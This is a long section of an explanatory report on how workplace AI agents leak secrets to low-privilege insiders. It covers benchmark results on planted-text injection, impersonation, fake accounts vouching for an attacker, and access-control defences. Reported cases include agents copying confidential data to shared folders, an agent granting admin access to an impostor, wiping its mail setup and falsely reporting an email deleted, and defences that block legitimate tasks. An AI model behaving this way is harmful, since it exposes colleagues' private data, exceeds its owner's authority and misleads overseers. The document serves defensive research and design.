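GLM is clearly worse than the other two models at resisting planted text. Thirty runs allow only a rough estimate, but its true failure rate on tasks like these is probably between 49% and 81%. The same calculation puts Opus between 2% and 21%, well below GLM's range.

The difference between Opus and Astra could easily be luck. If two successful attacks were randomly distributed among the 60 runs of two equally safe models, both would fall on the same model about half the time. Opus and GLM also ran at their maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a low one, so the table compares particular configurations of the models.

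It is easy to read too much into Astra's zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives a margin of exactly zero when a model never fails, which a reader might mistake for certainty.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, work out how common the side effect might still be. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit:

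p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs, the limit is 9.5%. An agent that obeyed one in ten planted instructions would probably have failed at least once, but an agent that obeyed one in twenty would have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30 runs.

Even the 9.5% upper limit is too low. Astra read the planted text in only 24 of its 30 runs, and the other six don't show whether it would obey the text. Counting only those 24 runs raises the limit to about 12%. The runs are also not independent, because each of the 15 tasks appears twice with different goals. Bowyer and colleagues warn that related questions like these add uncertainty. In the extreme case, where both versions of a task always had the same outcome, there would be only 15 independent results and the limit would be 18%, before accounting for the runs in which Astra didn't read the text.

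A success rate of a few per cent would matter to a patient insider. If 1 attempt in 20 worked and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would also give his colleagues another chance to notice him.

In another benchmark, *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models three times on each of 41 business tasks, using a commercial product that simulates a company's software. Every model, including Astra, followed planted text at least once. Much of that text stated a false fact instead of giving an order, which may be harder for an agent to recognise as an attack.

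Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They ran each model only once on each attack, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. They describe the zeros for Sonnet 5 as a floor effect, meaning the attacks were too weak to distinguish between the most robust models or to reveal what risk remains. The study covers three professions and a selection of attacks, with invented rules about who had authorised what. Only one person checked the judge's decisions. Yang and colleagues suggest repeated trials and attackers who adapt to the agent's actions.

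An insider who can see a shared agent's replies could adapt in that way, so the real rates could be higher than the measured ones. They may also be lower in some products, because the researchers tested the models in a research set-up without the approval steps that companies can require in products like ServiceNow's. The comparison between GLM and Opus is more likely to hold in a real workplace than any single percentage.

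### A good report and a leak in the same run

GLM had the highest task score of the three models in the table, although it carried out two thirds of the attacks. Across all six categories, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest task score of any model, at 0.877, and 33% of the attacks on it succeeded.

These results are compatible because the attacker usually wants the agent to do something in addition to the user's task. An agent can prepare an accurate valuation and also copy a client's details into a folder. The user checks the valuation's figures and finds nothing wrong, and the good result may make her less likely to look through the agent's other actions.

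Zhou and colleagues found the same combination on a larger scale. They ran 20 pairings of a model with the software that operates it on 328 cases each, for a total of 6,560 runs. The agent did something unsafe in 4,461 runs and still completed the task in 4,344 of those, or 97%, so finished work is poor evidence of safe conduct. Their cases include malicious tools and user messages as well as planted files, so the share of unsafe runs does not estimate the rate for a text-only insider.

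An agent can violate policy before correctly refusing a request. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents on requests that company policy allowed in one version of a simulated business and prohibited in another. In one example, an agent must find out whether a payment's recipient has passed verification before opening that recipient's confidential record. Some agents opened the record first, then found that verification had failed and correctly refused to pay. Two Gemini 4 configurations committed no other substantive harm, but they read protected records too early in about a third of the prohibited cases. Checking only whether the payment went through would have missed these violations.

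Those tests included no planted text, but early reading matters for a shared agent because it may keep what it read in its notes.

An agent's safety record alone is also a poor way to judge it. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations in the tests by Sadon and colleagues, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly, the fewest of any model. A company needs to measure correct task completion and safety violations separately, in the same runs.

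### Leaks that stay inside the company

The most important result for insiders is in an appendix. Yang and colleagues divided the attackers' goals into external ones, which used email, chat or web links, and internal ones, which put information in a shared folder or calendar that an unauthorised coworker could open. They compared the two for three models. These are the figures for static prompt injection:

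| Model | External goals achieved | Internal goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 14 (7%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 of 14 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 of 14 (21%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |

The agents read the planted text in nearly every run of both kinds, so exposure does not explain the gap. When the attacker used a background program instead, the three models together carried out 4 of 42 external goals and 36 of 48 internal ones.

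The agents' recorded reasoning suggests why. DeepSeek wrote a confidential client code to the shared folder after concluding, "There's no exfiltration. It seems safe enough." Exfiltration means moving data out to someone who should not have it. DeepSeek refused to email a user's request to an outside address, correctly identifying that as an exfiltration risk. It appears to have considered whether the information would leave the company but not which colleagues could open the folder.

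Opus 5 was much more careful, but one of its two failures was of this kind. It refused to record a project passphrase in the shared folder because it recognised an attempt to steal a credential. In a company valuation task, however, it saved its final answer there because a planted note asked it to. Unlike a passphrase, which is obviously secret, an answer looks like ordinary work, even if leaking it would be much worse for a bank.

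A contractor who belongs to the project can collect the leaked data from the shared folder, and the access log shows a member opening a file he has permission to read. If the finance manager's assistant saved its pay-review summary to a folder she shares with him, he would have the salary figures. As with the ServiceNow ticket, a filter on outside links would not catch the leak.

The internal and external goals differ in more than their destination, which weakens the comparison between them. Some internal goals involve only mild facts, such as the client's country, which an agent might share more readily than a passcode. The external group includes actions that reveal no secret, such as visiting a web page, and it counts workplace chat as external although colleagues can read it. The comparison also leaves out the most robust models.

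The totals also differ from the study's main results. For static prompt injection, the appendix lists 16 successful attacks out of 30 for DeepSeek, while the main results give a rate of 27%, or eight out of 30. GLM has 25 in the appendix and 20 in the main results, and Terra has 15 and eight. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the appendix reports a second set of runs, the measured rate can double from one set to the next. The gap runs in the same direction for all three models and both kinds of attack, so its direction is more trustworthy than its exact size.

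*CI-Work* (2026), a study with no attacker, is consistent with this. Fu, Qin and colleagues asked agents to pass on the information a recipient needed while leaving out sensitive material from the same search. The models were older, and another model simulated the company's tools. Agents generally disclosed less to people outside the company than to people inside it. GPT-5, for example, disclosed 4% of the sensitive items to outsiders and 18% to colleagues at the same level. GPT-4o was an exception, disclosing 10% to outsiders and 7% to colleagues at the same level.

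So some of the weakness exists before anyone plants anything. Agents seem to have learned that outsiders should not receive company secrets, but not that colleagues may have different permissions. An insider can exploit that with a note that doesn't have to persuade the agent to do anything it recognises as dangerous.

Reminding agents to check authorisation might help. Zhao and Lin told four models which authorisation checks to make, without revealing the results. On 12 tasks where just reading a record could break the rules, the models handled between 31% and 86% of the paired cases correctly without the reminder and at least 97% with it, so they could apply the rule once they knew to check. A similar reminder could tell an agent to find out who can open a folder before saving anything there, but nobody in those tests was trying to talk the agent out of checking.

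## Agents of Chaos and SwarmLeak: colleagues who ask an agent for secrets

An insider who shares a chat with an agent can ask for what he wants, read the answer and ask again, rather than plant a note and wait. Two experiments from 2026 tested this. In Agents of Chaos, people spent two weeks talking to live agents and recorded what went wrong. In SwarmLeak, a language model played the prying colleague in 1,680 conversations, enough to calculate how often each agent gave something away.

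### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, memory and software tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service similar to Slack. The agents could run commands on their machines, keep notes between conversations and edit their own operating instructions. According to Bau Lab's project website (2026), no human had to approve individual actions.

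Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly as non-owners, who could message an agent but had no right to its owner's mail or files. A contractor messaging his company's team agent is in much the same position. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases, including ten agent failures and one successful collaboration between two agents. They add five cases in which an attack failed.

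In one case, agents named Mira and Doug did most of what a non-owner asked, including running commands and listing and moving files. Another agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, though most had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, Ash sent him the contents of nine emails between other people.

In another case, the researchers put invented personal details in an owner's mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in one email, but later returned the whole email, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The agent apparently recognised the number as sensitive when the request named it, but not when it was one line in a longer message. A filter on users' requests would also have struggled, since asking an assistant for an email is normal.

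In a third case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was not the owner's in the channel where the two had already been talking. In a new private channel, Ash relied on the display name alone, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

Ash also did damage without disclosing any information. A non-owner wanted a confidential email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole mail set-up, which the owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An investigator who relied on Ash's account would have wrongly concluded that the email had been deleted.

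### What a counterexample can show

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist, not to estimate failure rates. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an agent obeys only its owner, but it doesn't show how often the agent will obey somebody else. The researchers did not document every failed attempt, so readers can't calculate what share of attempts succeeded. They also can't use the cases to compare models, because Ash alone appears in eight of the sixteen.

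The set-up was also more permissive than most workplace products. The agents had unrestricted access to their machines, and the software was unfinished, with scheduled tasks that often failed to run. Claude Tag, by contrast, keeps stored credentials out of the agent's reach and blocks unapproved websites. These controls would have prevented some of the damage, but they would not have stopped an agent from disclosing an email it was allowed to open.

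The same caution applies to the refusals. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a planted-instruction attack, and another refused to alter email records. But several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. If the study had ended a few days earlier, impersonation might have been counted among the attacks the agents resisted.

An agent may correctly refuse a request on the basis of a poor check. Mira and Doug rejected an email from someone who said he was their real owner and that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. They were right to reject it, but they checked the claim by asking the Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer.

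Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from deeper ones. The missing ID check is fixable, at least on Discord, by storing the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions. They think a deeper failure is that the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a dependable representation of whom they served, who was merely talking to them and what they owed to each. They argue that a language model can't reliably authenticate an instruction because it receives instructions and data mixed together. This is a good argument against leaving authentication to the model, but a weaker one against assigning it to software outside the model, which can read a verified user ID from the chat platform before the agent opens anything.

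### A confidentiality policy under questioning

In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) counted both successes and failures. They wrote 24 fictional group chats set in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each chat, an agent they call the victim can look up one confidential record, such as a hospital patient's. Its instructions let it use the record for its work but forbid it from posting any of five protected fields, which include the person's name and date of birth.

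The attackers pose as colleagues and know what kinds of information they want, but their own tools can't open the victim's record, which creates an authority gap. The return path is the victim's reply in the chat. GLM 5.2, a large model from Z.ai, wrote all the attackers' messages, following one of seven conversational strategies. It adapted to the victim's answers but was not allowed to invent emergencies or claim authority its role did not give it.

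Every victim model went through each scenario with each strategy twice, once against a single attacker and once against four, for a total of 336 runs. A run ended at the first leak or when the attackers used up their budget of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Victim model | Leaked to one attacker | Leaked to four attackers | Looked up a protected field, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
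| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 95.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

Depending on the model, agents leaked anywhere from almost always to never. Size does not explain the difference, since Muse Glimmer has a quarter as many parameters as GPT-OSS. All five are open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, often to keep sensitive data in-house. An agent running on Nemotron or Qwen3-8B might keep the data on the company's own computers but still give it to any employee who asked.

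The results are less specific to low-privilege insiders because in half of the scenarios the first attacker is the victim's team leader. The single-attacker runs always use the first attacker, and the published rates pool these scenarios with those in which everyone has equal rank. An agent may be more likely to refuse a contractor than its team leader, so the rates for contractors could be lower.

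A company that has tested an agent only with direct questions still has to test it with planted text, even if the agent did as well as GLM 5.2. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the same maker, carried out two thirds of the planted instructions in APEX-Harm, though the two models and the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Looking up a secret without telling it

GLM 5.2 looked up protected data in 108 of its 168 runs against a single attacker but disclosed any of it in only one. The victims' instructions did not contain the protected values, so a model could leak only what it had looked up. GPT-OSS leaked data in 62% of the runs in which it opened the record, compared with about 1% for GLM.

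Muse Glimmer avoided leaks differently, by rarely opening the record. An audit of the chat alone would give it almost the same score as GLM, though GLM had the secret in its working context far more often. SwarmLeak allowed the victim to read its own record, but after that a single careless reply could put the protected values in the chat. In one recorded run, Nemotron opened the record, kept the values out of its first two replies and posted all five in its third.

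*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a privacy benchmark, therefore examines what agents acquire as well as what they say. According to Farajidizaji and colleagues, it shows that follow-up questions can draw out information an agent looked up but left out of its first answer. The risk is greater when an agent keeps notes, because it may save what it read while refusing the contractor, giving him another chance to get it the next day.

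Companies that run agents should record lookups and disclosures separately. A rise in lookups prompted by one person's questions could warn them before anything leaks. The signal would be noisy, because agents also open records for honest colleagues.

### When the rule is only in the prompt

Four of the five victim agents leaked protected data even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. A model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt, and the rule doesn't limit which records the agent can open or which messages it can send.

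Such rules do help, but how much depends on the model. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 562 simulated workplace group chats with no attacker. The assistant spoke for one employee and had notes about that person's private life, such as a health condition. A colleague then asked an ordinary question, for example about scheduling. An answer counted as useful if it drew on at least one relevant preference or constraint from the notes. The results below are for three of the models.

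| Model | Leaks with no privacy prompt | Leaks with the strictest prompt | Useful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 9% | 82% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 9% | 75% → 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 54% | 67% → 64% |

The strict prompt prevented most of the leaks by the two stronger models but made their answers less useful. It made little difference to the small Llama model. A longer prompt that split the privacy decision into steps cut Llama's leaks to 22%, but its useful answers fell to 50%.

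Ruzzetti and colleagues also compared group chats with private ones, this time telling each model who should not receive the information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the private conversations and 27% of the group ones. A company that tests its agent only in one-to-one chats may therefore underestimate how often it will leak in a channel. When asked follow-up questions, the stronger models could often identify who was in the chat and what was inappropriate to share, yet they had leaked anyway. Writing the rule more clearly may not help much with these leaks.

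*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) again found large differences between models, this time in a simulated social network for agents. An instruction not to disclose private information reduced GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. A company that keeps the same prompt but changes its agent's model could lose most of the prompt's protection.

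### One colleague or four

The four attackers in SwarmLeak planned in a private channel, and a coordinating model chose who spoke next. They still did no better than one attacker against any of the five victims. They did worse against GPT-OSS, which leaked in 75 of 168 runs, compared with 99 for a single attacker, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. When Nemotron leaked, it disclosed less of the record to a group than to one attacker. Averaged over all runs, it disclosed 68% of the protected fields to four attackers and 85% to one.

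A likely reason is that groups used part of their 200,000 tokens for private discussion and the coordinator's choices, while a lone attacker could use the same number entirely for questioning the victim. GPT-OSS and GLM looked up protected data less often when they faced groups, which suggests that the groups pressed them less.

Given this result, a security team with a fixed testing budget could sensibly start with one simulated attacker. The result is less informative about real collusion, because four employees working together each have their own time, access and knowledge of the company, rather than a share of one person's time. They also run a greater risk, since any of them may confess or be caught.

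SwarmLeak also banned invented claims, so it left out the situation in which a group would probably help most. Corroboration is most valuable to someone who is lying, because a colleague who makes a routine request and tells the truth doesn't need others to back them up.

### False identities that vouch for one another

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how the company's researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-generation models. In one test, the attacker controlled three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only ordinary registration. All three contacted the same agent about a nonexistent audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it.

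Many agents complied. One listed five people or agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions, which could affect everything it did afterwards. These agents had looked for confirmation, as a careful employee might, but the attacker controlled everyone they asked. Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", meaning that several people vouching for a request does not prove it is authorised.

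This does not contradict SwarmLeak. Microsoft Research published no compliance rate and no comparison with a single account making the same false claim, so the three accounts may have added a lot or very little. The victims in the two studies ran on different models and guarded different things. The studies suggest that extra attackers add little when they only repeat a request, but don't show how much they add when they support a lie.

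An ordinary contractor usually can't create accounts for three fake colleagues in his company's workspace, because the company issues the accounts. That obstacle is a reason not to let people or agents register themselves on an internal platform. It is smaller for the North Korean workers with stolen identities whom Verizon describes, though they would need jobs under more than one name at the same company.

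An insider may be able to use other agents instead of human accomplices. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker got one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour and nudged a few more to support the accusation. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up their own evidence. In a third test, the attacker used one agent as a go-between to question a second, and it passed back a medical schedule, a disability accommodation and an emergency contact. The attacker never contacted the second agent, and the go-between's questions showed no sign of his involvement. Blocking a contractor's access to the finance team's agent would achieve little if he could still message an agent that the finance agent trusts.

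In the worst case, a single message passed through all six agents in a test group. Each agent disclosed private data and forwarded the message, which circulated for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their action limits. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how far and how fast messages travel, recording which agent sent what to whom, and training models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted.

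### A small leak rate over many attempts

A leak rate of 0.6% sounds low, but an insider whose first attempt fails can start another conversation. If each attempt leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GLM 5.2, with p = 0.006 and n = 100:

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

A defender who accepts a 0.6% risk of a leak per attempt has about a 6% chance of at least one leak after 10 attempts, 45% after 100, and 84% after 300.

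The 45% figure is based on a leak rate estimated from one leak in 168 runs. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.015% to 3.3%, which would put the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts anywhere from under 2% to 96%. The calculation shows how quickly small risks add up, but it is not a forecast for GLM 5.2.

A defender can also work backwards from the risk he is willing to accept. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives an approximation for the number of attempts N that a system can withstand:

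N ≈ L / pᵏ

Here L is the highest acceptable chance of any breach, k is the number of independent defences, and p is the chance that an attack gets past each one. If a company accepts a 1% chance of a leak and relies only on a model that leaks 0.6% of the time, it exceeds that limit by the second attempt. With a second, equally good defence, it could face about 278 attempts before reaching the limit.

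The second defence must not fail for the same reasons as the first. Another language model reading the same conversation might make the same mistake. A program that compares each outgoing message with the protected values would be more independent. Farajidizaji and colleagues used one to detect leaks in their experiment, and a company that holds the records could run one before a message appears. The program would catch a date of birth but miss a medical condition described in other words.

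### Whether attempts are independent

SwarmLeak's 0.6% leak rate for GLM is an average over 24 scenarios, and some may be much riskier than others, so it can't be used alone to calculate one insider's chance of success over repeated attempts. Suppose that GLM leaks one time in seven in one scenario and never in the other 23, which still averages 0.6%. An insider in the risky scenario would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. But in a scenario chosen at random, the chance of a leak after 100 attempts would be about 4%, rather than the 45% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance.

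*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the same effect in tests where models get many tries at a problem. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average success rate can rise much more slowly when the problems vary widely in difficulty. This slower rise is less reassuring for a company with 24 agents than for a company with one, because an insider who can message all of them may find the weak one.

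For other reasons too, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. SwarmLeak began every run with a fresh conversation, but a real insider remembers what the agent told him last time, and an agent that keeps notes may too. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested 26 models, found that privacy violations increased as conversations with several users went on. In the simulation by Priyanshu and colleagues, a reply leaked private information 12.8% of the time when it followed a leaking reply and 1.6% of the time otherwise. The topic may explain part of that gap, since agents disclosed far more in forums for introductions than in technical ones.

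Other agents sometimes work against the insider. In Agents of Chaos, a researcher made the same request to the agents Doug and Mira. Doug noticed and warned Mira, which had already complied but said it would stop. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's post about privacy became popular, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Human colleagues may notice as well. Each attempt in SwarmLeak is a whole conversation, so a contractor who made 100 attempts in a shared channel would spend weeks asking for patient or salary details in front of his coworkers. He would attract less attention in private messages to the agent. A daily limit on the sensitive lookups each person can prompt would reduce n directly in either setting.

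### What zero leaks in 336 runs leaves open

Muse Glimmer never leaked, but the method that gave an upper limit for GPT-6 Astra in APEX-Harm applies here too. With no leaks in 336 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/336) ≈ 0.9%

Farajidizaji and colleagues put the same limit at about 1%, so Muse's perfect record is compatible with a higher leak rate than the 0.6% measured for GLM. At a rate of 0.9%, an insider who made 100 attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one leak.

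The limit is also specific to this test, in which Muse opened the record in only 33 of the 336 runs and had nothing to disclose in the rest. Not opening the record is a strength if the agent behaves the same way at work, but an agent whose job is to process patient records will have them open for good reasons when a colleague starts asking. Only the 33 runs are informative about that situation, and zero leaks in 33 runs is consistent with a leak rate as high as almost 9%.

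In a large company, even a rate far below 1% might matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a system that will receive a million queries has to cope with the one-in-a-million query, which a small evaluation will probably miss. Most questions from employees are not attacks, so the number of questions overstates the danger from insiders. But honest questions can also draw out a secret, as they did in MuPPET's chats, and a low-privilege insider who reads the channel sees the answer even if someone else asked.

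## Participant-aware access control: a proposed rule for what an agent may use

The contractor in the salary example can learn his colleagues' pay because the company's agent is allowed to use a file that he is not allowed to read. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose closing that gap with participant-aware access control. Under this rule, an AI system may use a piece of information in an exchange only if every participant is allowed to read it.

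The main example is an email assistant. Bob, who cannot open Alice's mailbox, sends her a message containing a hidden request for a project's revenue. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, the assistant looks up the figure and puts it in the draft, disguised as the date of a meeting. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it.

Alice's manager could legitimately ask for the same figure in the same words, so Bhatt and colleagues want software to check permissions instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Under their rule, the assistant may use only material that both Alice and Bob can read. If Bob copies in a third person, that person must be able to read it too. In a shared document, the assistant may use only material that everyone who can read the document can also read.

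### Where the check sits

A company could check permissions before the agent searches, after the search but before the model reads the results, or just before the answer goes out. Bhatt and colleagues want permissions checked before any content reaches the model. They consider output filters inadequate because such filters would miss a revenue figure disguised as a date and usually lack information about what each recipient may read.

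*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes checking permissions even earlier. Software would identify the permissions that everyone in a channel shares and give the agent a credential limited to those, so it could not fetch the salary file. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software and would benefit if companies adopted this design. The design may also be hard to build. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a finance chief's agent answering questions in a chat channel, and points out that there is no standard way to limit the agent to the permissions that all the channel's members share.

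Both designs leave the decision to ordinary software, which cannot be persuaded by a message. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* also recommends access checks outside the model.

Bhatt and colleagues claim that their design "provably protects confidentiality" because a model cannot reveal a document it never received, however cleverly Bob words his email. The protection holds only if the permission lists are correct and the software has identified every participant.

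One half of the proposal covers fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a company's own documents. Because a fine-tuned model may repeat what it learned, only people who can read every document in its training set may use it. Microsoft has deployed a version of this rule in its Copilot Tuning product. The other half covers what an agent may retrieve. Bhatt and colleagues report no deployment of that half and no test of how many leaks it would stop or how many answers it would make worse.

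### Alice, Bob and Carol

Suppose Alice may read documents 1, 2 and 3, Bob may read 2 and 3, and Carol may read only 3. A reply to all three may draw only on what their permissions have in common:

{1, 2, 3} ∩ {2, 3} ∩ {3} = {3}

The agent may use the same documents whichever of them asks. If Alice writes to Bob alone, it may use documents 2 and 3, and if she asks the agent privately, it may use all three.

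So far the result is the same as scoping the channel to Carol, its least-privileged member. Then Dan joins, and he can read documents 1 and 2 but not 3. There is now no document that all four people can read, so the agent can use none of the three, although each person can read at least one.

The old thread can also reveal the contents of document 3 to Dan, because the agent posted an answer based on it before he joined. If the chat service shows new members earlier messages, he can read that answer, and no check on the agent's next search will prevent that. The agent might also reread the thread to answer Dan's first question and repeat what it had taken from document 3.

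Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, offers a rule for the agent's part of this problem. Liu's design is for a personal agent with one owner, but the same test works in a channel. Each item in the agent's memory carries a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. Write V for the people present now and Aud(m) for the list attached to item m. The agent may use the item only if

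V ⊆ Aud(m)

which means that everyone present now is on the item's list. The list for the old answer contains Alice, Bob and Carol, so the agent leaves the answer out while Dan is there. It can use the answer again when any of the original three talk without him. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public information.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries. A summary of several items is open only to people who were on the list for every item. Lists never widen automatically. If the company later lets Dan read document 3, the agent may use the document in conversations that include him, but the old answer stays closed to him until someone grants him access to that answer specifically.

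In this example, the company could fine-tune a model on all three documents for Alice alone, on documents 2 and 3 for Alice and Bob, or on document 3 for everyone in the original group. Bhatt and colleagues favour the option where the number of people times the number of documents is largest, which is the model for Alice and Bob (2 × 2 = 4, against 3 for each of the others). Carol would then have to use a general model.

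### Who counts as a participant

The rule stops Bob because he both wrote the planted text and receives the reply. In the Slack AI demonstration, the attacker wrote the planted text but didn't receive the reply. The developer asked for her own key, and the answer went only to her. A check on recipients would therefore have allowed the answer, and the key would still have leaked through the link.

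Slack could have treated everyone who wrote a retrieved message as a participant, much as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do in their design. That would have kept the key out of any answer that also drew on the attacker's post. But if a search returned posts by a hundred colleagues, the answer could then use only what all hundred may read. Bhatt and colleagues define an active participant as "any user involved in the interaction with the system", which leaves it unclear whether someone who wrote a retrieved message counts.

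The software must also have the list of recipients before the agent starts searching. An email reply comes with that list, but an agent doing a longer job may choose a destination halfway through. In APEX-Harm, agents gathered a client's details for their user and then saved them in a shared folder. In Costello's ServiceNow test, the agents opened the protected ticket before they copied it into the attacker's ticket. A check at the start would have found only the user, who was entitled to read everything. To stop these leaks, the software has to check again when the agent picks a destination, which requires a record of what information the agent has used.

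### Following data through the agent's work

FIDES, another Microsoft design, keeps such a record. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how each piece of data can carry a label listing its permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces, the label on the result lists only the readers permitted to see both. A summary of documents 2 and 3 could therefore go to Alice and Bob but not to Carol. FIDES checks the label when the agent tries to act, so the agent doesn't have to choose the destination in advance. A separate label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

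CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by separating planning from reading. One language model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and never receives the retrieved text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts values such as a name or an amount. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool runs.

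Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false value for a step that is already there. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, showed this with a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message, but the message contained a false ID, so someone else got access. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that only the strictest of three CaMeL variants stopped every attack of this general kind, and that complete policies are hard to write.

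Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL would not stop their email attack either, because looking up information and drafting a reply are both legitimate steps, and a disguised figure could get past its policies. This argument is convincing for a policy that inspects the wording of a draft, but less so for one that tracks where data came from, since a date derived from the revenue figure would keep the figure's label. However, the tracking ends if Alice sends the draft herself.

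CaMeL's protection has reduced the number of tasks agents complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The system that the paper introduces completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined CaMeL's refusals more directly by checking its decisions on individual tool calls. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice. CaMeL blocked the correct amount as well as three wrong ones, with both Claude models tested.

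Other systems that track data have done better than CaMeL. With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1, though both models are now old. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its data-flow controls raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% compared with no defence, although they blocked some safe actions by one model that already did nearly everything right. The effect on task success seems to depend on how a system handles untrusted data and how well its policies are written, so CaMeL's result should not count against data tracking in general.

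### Rules for tools

Under mandatory access control, a system enforces rules that file owners and program users can't override. Ji and colleagues' design, SEAgent, applies this to agents. The researchers label each tool, agent and database, for instance by how sensitive its actions are and whether its contents are trustworthy. SEAgent records how information moves between them and checks the path so far against a set of rules before a tool runs. One rule blocks consequential changes after the agent has read unfiltered material from outside. Other rules can allow an action or have SEAgent ask the user.

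No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank. On tasks that needed one tool, SEAgent made 75% of tool calls correctly, compared with 70% for the unprotected agent, but on tasks that needed two, it made 71% correctly, compared with 79%. In a second version of the test, which used SEAgent's memory component, it averaged 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent.

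These figures don't measure how much of AgentDojo's ordinary work the same rules would block. The rules could block a larger share there, because many of its tasks require acting on outside information, the kind of work that Girrens and Wang's strict labels often blocked.

| Design | What the software checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant rule | Whether every participant may read the information | Not measured | Not measured |
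| CaMeL | Where each value in a tool call came from | 0 of 629 on AgentDojo | 29 of 97 tasks completed on AgentDojo |
| SEAgent | Which labelled sources preceded a tool call | 0% on AgentDojo | 68–75% correct on API-Bank, against 63–79% with no protection |

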